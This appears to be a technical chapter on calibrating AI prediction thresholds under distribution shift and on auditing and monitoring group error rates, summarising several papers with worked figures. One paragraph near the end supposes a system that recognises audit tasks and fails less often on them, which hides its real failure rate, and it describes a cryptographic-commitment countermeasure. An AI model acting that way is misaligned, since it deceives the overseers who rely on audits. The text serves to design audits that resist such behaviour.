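The effect is easy to trace in the first three rows because their groups are ranges of the model's own confidence. In the original mix, Qwen3-4B used the shared threshold and answered all the easy and medium questions and a little over half of the hard ones, or about 85% of the total. Hard questions made up about 21% of its answers in that mix, and they make up about 35% in the new mix with the same threshold.

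With such groups, a shift towards hard questions is by definition also a shift towards low confidence, which might have produced the failures artificially. But when another model judged the difficulty (last three rows), the shared threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, so the definition cannot fully explain the failures.

Separate thresholds did well partly because they were conservative. With its own groups, Qwen3-4B's average error under separate thresholds was 3.4%, about a third of the limit. In a related test on the shifted mix, the tree answered 35.0% of the questions for Qwen3-4B, and the worst group's error exceeded 10% in 1.0% of trials. A single threshold that answered the same number of questions had the same result.

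Gemma's 11% violation rate is more likely to come from Salem and colleagues' uncorrected search over 100 thresholds, and from noise in test results when a model answers few questions, than from scores that rank questions poorly, which is the cause they give. A valid procedure responds to a poor ranking by abstaining more, and it still keeps within the limit.

The most extreme change in group mix adds a group that was absent from calibration. Qwen3-4B, calibrated only on questions that were easy for another model, got 23.3% of its answers to the hard ones wrong.

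### When the inputs within a group change

Sometimes the developer causes the change. Salem and colleagues kept Qwen3-4B's threshold but switched to a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Its error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions instead of 67.4%. Switching to a more formally worded prompt did not require a new threshold.

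After a change like this, a developer usually has old labelled examples and plenty of new unlabelled ones. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that this data is not enough to find good class thresholds unless the developer knows something about how the population changed.

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and 10% of its scans show an unfamiliar shadow. The classifier gives a certain disease a very low probability on those scans. Another 10% of the scans show the disease in its usual form. There are two possibilities:

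- The shadow is a harmless flaw in the image, and none of those patients have the disease.
- The shadow is a new sign of the disease, and all of those patients have it.

The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so a method without new labels must treat them the same way. If the shadow is a sign of the disease, half of all patients with the disease have shadowed scans. To stay within a 10% error limit, the prediction sets must then list the disease for at least 80% of the shadowed scans. If the shadow is harmless, all of those listings are wrong, and 8% of all prediction sets contain a needless label.

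In general, if a share θ of the class could lie in the doubtful region, the method must include the label in at least a share (θ − α)/θ of the prediction sets there. Collecting more unlabelled scans would give a more precise estimate of how often shadows occur, but it would not show what the shadows mean.

### Assumptions that make new labels unnecessary

A developer can avoid collecting new labels by assuming a link between the old population and the new one. Han and colleagues give two examples:

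- Under label shift, inputs with a given true label look the same as before, and only the shares of the labels change. The old class thresholds remain valid.
- Under covariate shift, the kinds of input change in frequency, but each kind of input has the same chance of each label as before. The developer can reweight the old examples by how much more common inputs like them have become. This requires every new kind of input to have appeared in the old data.

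In the scanner example, assuming covariate shift would be enough if the old labelled scans included the same shadows. Other methods assume a limit on how much the population has changed. Unlabelled data can sometimes contradict such assumptions but cannot confirm them.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can reduce coverage. Han and colleagues simulated label shift with 60 classes and a 90% coverage target. The worst class had 89.2% coverage with separate class thresholds set on the old data, and 88.7% with an uncorrected shared threshold. Reweighting the inputs, which suits covariate shift, lowered its coverage to 79.9%.

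### The labelled audit

Without such an assumption, the developer needs labelled examples from the new population. Han and colleagues set thresholds for K classes from these examples, with a total failure probability of δ:

1. Give each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).
2. If a class has m labelled examples and (1 − α)^m is greater than δ/(2K), set its threshold to infinity, so that its label enters every set.
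3. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which a binomial count, with m trials and success probability 1 − α, has a chance of at most δ/(2K) of reaching k. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

Step 3 works because the k-th smallest score is too low only if at least k of the m examples come from the easiest 1 − α of the class. The calculation is the same as for a high-confidence guarantee without shift, but every example now comes from the new population. Each class needs

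m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

With a 10% error limit and δ at 5%, the minimum is 74 examples per class for 60 classes and 91 for 345 classes. The factor of 2 reserves half of δ for a second guarantee, that no threshold is much too loose. A developer who needs only the coverage guarantee could divide δ by K instead of 2K, which lowers the minimums to 68 and 84.

With only the minimum number of examples per class, the sets may be far larger than necessary. About 2 ln(2K/δ)/η² examples per class are enough to also keep every class's coverage within η of the target. For 60 classes and a margin of 5 percentage points, this formula gives about 6,200, although a rough calculation with the exact binomial distribution gives about 1,200.

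Han and colleagues prove that the growth rate cannot be improved in the worst case. If ε is the permitted error in each threshold, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

K × ε⁻² × log K.

The factor K is there because each class needs its own examples. The factor ε⁻² is there because halving the difference between two similar populations quadruples the number of examples needed to tell them apart. The factor log K comes from having to get every class right at once. With more classes, each one needs a smaller chance of error, and each further batch of examples cuts that chance by a constant factor. The proof covers only audits that fix the number of examples from each class in advance, so audits that choose later examples based on earlier ones might need fewer.

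Rare classes add to the labelling needed when examples come from ordinary traffic. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues labelled 31,395 random examples, an average of 91 per class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes had too few examples for a finite threshold. For a 90% chance that every class had enough, they had to label enough examples to expect about 137 from the rarest class.

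### Old thresholds under real shifts

Separate class thresholds set on old data sometimes help even after the data change. Han and colleagues compared them with a shared threshold, also set on old data, under several real changes and with a 90% coverage target. Each cell in the table gives the result for the shared threshold, then for the separate ones. The "weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

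| Change | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people performing filmed actions | 60 | 88.1%, 88.1% | 73.5%, 81.0% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Noise added to small photographs | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 56.4%, 70.6% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 81.5%, 89.3% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 86.9%, 78.0% | 4.9, 13.9 |
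| A different motion sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |

Separate thresholds helped the weakest classes in the first three rows. In the change from sketches to photographs, they made the weakest tenth of classes worse and nearly tripled the size of the sets, although the single worst class improved from 45.6% to 61.7%. With the new sensor, both kinds of threshold failed. It was not possible to predict these different outcomes from the old thresholds alone.

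A modest number of new labels can help more than many old ones. On the filmed actions, ordinary separate calibration on the new people, once it had about 42 examples per class, did better for the weakest tenth than the old thresholds, which used about 334. The high-confidence audit produced larger sets than ordinary separate calibration on the same data, 4.4 times as large with 79 examples per class and 2.25 times as large with 149.

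### From photographs to sketches

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, August 2026) shows how badly single classes can fail when overall coverage still looks acceptable. Sharma and Dutta calibrated three vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on ImageNet photographs with APS scores and a 90% target. These models classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without any training on that particular task. They were then tested on sketches of the same 1,000 classes, with about 50 sketches per class.

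Overall coverage was about 86% for all three models. The worst class had 0%, and between 10% and 12% of the classes were below 70%. To test whether chance could explain this, Sharma and Dutta simulated 1,000 classes that all had a true coverage of 90%, with the same numbers of test images as in the real data. The lowest measured coverage among the simulated classes fell below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations, whereas 100 or more of the real classes were below 70%.

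The table gives the results for CLIP. Conf-OT is a method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the model's scores with the calibration data.

| Calibration | Overall coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate thresholds from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds from photographs | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
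| Conf-OT | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate thresholds from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Thresholds set on photographs failed on sketches because different classes were difficult there. A class's threshold on photographs correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.20) with the one it needed on sketches. Its coverage on sketches correlated with the model's accuracy on those sketches (about 0.7), but hardly with anything the researchers measured on photographs. Using the model's guesses as labels for the sketches made matters worse, because the guesses were wrong for exactly the classes that needed correcting. Between 36% and 57% of classes then fell below 70% coverage.

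More accurate models did not solve the problem. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of the sketches correctly, compared with 66% for the smallest, but coverage stayed below 70% for about a tenth of the classes. Raising the overall target to 99.9% did not solve it either. CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage, even though the average set contained 453 labels.

In Sharma and Dutta's own simulation, the lowest of 1,000 classes could easily measure 75% coverage even if all of them truly had 90%. The 75% in the last row, which they describe as still below the target, may therefore not be a real shortfall. The same caution applies to their test with fewer labels, where the worst class had 41% to 46% coverage with ten labelled sketches per class. Each class's threshold is then the highest of ten scores, and the lowest coverage from 1,000 such thresholds would typically be about 48% even if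 the method worked exactly as the theory predicts. These results show how many labels are needed to protect every class at once, not that separate calibration on the new population fails.

A developer without labelled sketches could have the classifier abstain whenever its prediction set is large. When SigLIP abstained on sets of more than five labels, it kept 74% of the sketches, with a measured coverage of 90%. That coverage is not guaranteed, and most of the difficult sketches are left for someone else to classify.

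### Checking one group after launch

Suppose a developer labels 30 recent requests from one group and finds three errors. The observed rate is 10%, but a group with a true error rate of 20% would produce three or fewer errors 12% of the time. The exact binomial interval for the true rate, with a 10% failure probability in each direction, runs from about 4% to 21%.

In an audit with a 10% limit, a group therefore passes if its upper bound is at most 10% and fails if its lower bound is above 10%. Otherwise the result is unresolved, as it is here. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting small groups this way, with their size, the confidence interval and the smallest difference the audit could have detected. The developer can then collect more data, pool groups, or look for other evidence, such as which features the system uses.

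Showing that a group fails can take far fewer requests than showing that it is safe. At a 10% error rate, a group's first two requests would both be wrong only 1% of the time, whereas passing requires at least 22 requests. But when the outcome is common, a very small group is too small to give a clear answer, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If a lender rejects 60% of all applicants, it will reject all five members of a small group 7.8% of the time by chance.

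Comparing two groups takes even more data. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, calculated the chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in how often a model identifies the patients who need attention. The chance was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. For groups this small, a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the model works equally well for both.

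A general audit cannot replace a check of each group. A random sample of 400 requests contains about four from a group that makes up 1% of requests. According to deVadoss, such an audit provides no evidence at all about that group.

### Searching many groups

A developer who tests 100 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect up to five false alarms on average even if every group is within its limit. If the developer searches for the worst group and then tests it on the same data, its error rate will look higher than it really is.

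One remedy is to limit the share of false alarms among flagged groups, as *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does with a 1995 method by Benjamini and Hochberg. The method sorts the groups by p-value, from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 10% among 100 groups, it finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.1/100, and flags the first k groups. This suits a first screening, after which someone examines each flagged group more closely.

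The other remedy is a set of confidence bounds that all hold at the same time. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) computes such bounds for very large collections of groups, such as every possible range of ages and incomes. The developer can search the collection freely and still trust the bound for any group they find. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. A simpler approach is to search one half of the data and test the groups found on the other half.

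### Which cases get a label

These calculations assume a random sample from the group, but a system's own decisions often determine which cases receive a true label. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect are ill, and a platform that reviews only flagged messages never sees the harmful ones it missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests, where it is known as verification bias. It also cites a 2023 finding that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance.

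The developer can correct for unequal selection if every case has a known, non-zero chance of review. Suppose an assistant acted on 10,000 requests. Staff review all 500 low-confidence requests and a random 1 in 20 of the other 9,500 (475 requests).

| Confidence | Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| High | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | 100 |

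The raw error rate among reviewed requests is 105 in 975, or 10.8%. Weighting each reviewed request by one over its chance of selection gives 200 errors in 10,000, or 2.0%. This estimate depends heavily on the few errors found among high-confidence requests, because each counts as 20.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to estimate how much harmful content people see on a platform. A language model labels the content, so its mistakes must be measured too. The paper shows that a convenient set of test cases can give the wrong error rates, for instance if the model does worse on posts that many people see. The cases used to check the labels should come from the same random sample, with the same weights.

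Some systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a system fails on 10% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of audit tasks and fails on only 5% of those. The audit will find a failure rate of 6%. deVadoss proposes choosing a random subset of live tasks before they arrive and publishing a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the choice without disclosing it. The system then cannot tell which tasks will be audited, and the auditor cannot change the selection afterwards. deVadoss tested the idea only in simulations.

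### Repeated checks

A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Methods for continuous monitoring instead limit the chance of raising any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

One approach uses betting, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). A simple version reverses the bets in Transfer-Informed Betting. The gambler, again starting with $1, bets that errors are more common than the limit α, and each labelled request multiplies the wealth by

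1 + b × (X − α),

where X is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the error rate never exceeds α, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check it after every request. With a 10% limit and b set to 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer by 0.8. If the true error rate is 30%, an alarm takes a little over 20 labelled requests on average. If it is 20%, it takes well over 100.

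Another approach, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced, compares the average risk since launch with the risk before launch. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on average risk since launch > upper bound on original risk + tolerance.

The lower bound holds at all times at once. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies the same idea to models that keep adapting after launch. But a long average reacts slowly. If a group's error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%, the average takes 13 weeks to rise by 3 points, even with perfect measurements.

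Collecting true labels is the main expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by using a second model to label most of the data. Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 6% on 10,000 unlabelled requests. On 200 requests with true labels, they give 7%, but the true rate is 9%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad its labels are. Worse labels only make the estimate noisier. Methods that use no true labels need assumptions about the deployed model's scores that are hard to check.

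### Monitoring compared with a guarantee

For a typical assistant, Basu recommended guaranteeing only the overall error and monitoring each intent. A high-confidence guarantee for a class requires evidence that its error rate is within the limit, so a class with too few examples gets none. Monitoring instead leaves a class in use until there is evidence that its error rate is too high. For a rare class, the absence of an alarm may only mean that there are few labels.

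Suppose an intent makes up 1% of traffic and has an error rate of 20%, twice the limit. With 22 calibration examples, the intent has a 0.7% chance of passing the exact binomial test. If the developer skips that test and instead labels 500 random requests a week, about five will come from this intent. At that rate, the betting method would take more than 20 weeks to raise an alarm. Monitoring many intents takes even longer, because the developer has to divide the false-alarm probability among them.

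A guarantee describes the population at the time of calibration, and only later labels can show that the population has changed. After an alarm, the developer can recalibrate on new examples, but each new certificate is another chance to approve a bad threshold by luck. deVadoss compares ways to limit this risk. One is to halve the allowed failure probability each time, starting with δ/2 for the first certificate and δ/4 for the second, so that the total never exceeds δ. With both α and δ at 10%, the first certificate then requires 29 error-free examples and the fifth requires 55. Another method, called alpha-investing, restores some of the allowed failure probability with every certificate issued. This keeps later certificates achievable, but it limits only the expected proportion of certificates that are wrong, not the chance that any of them is wrong.
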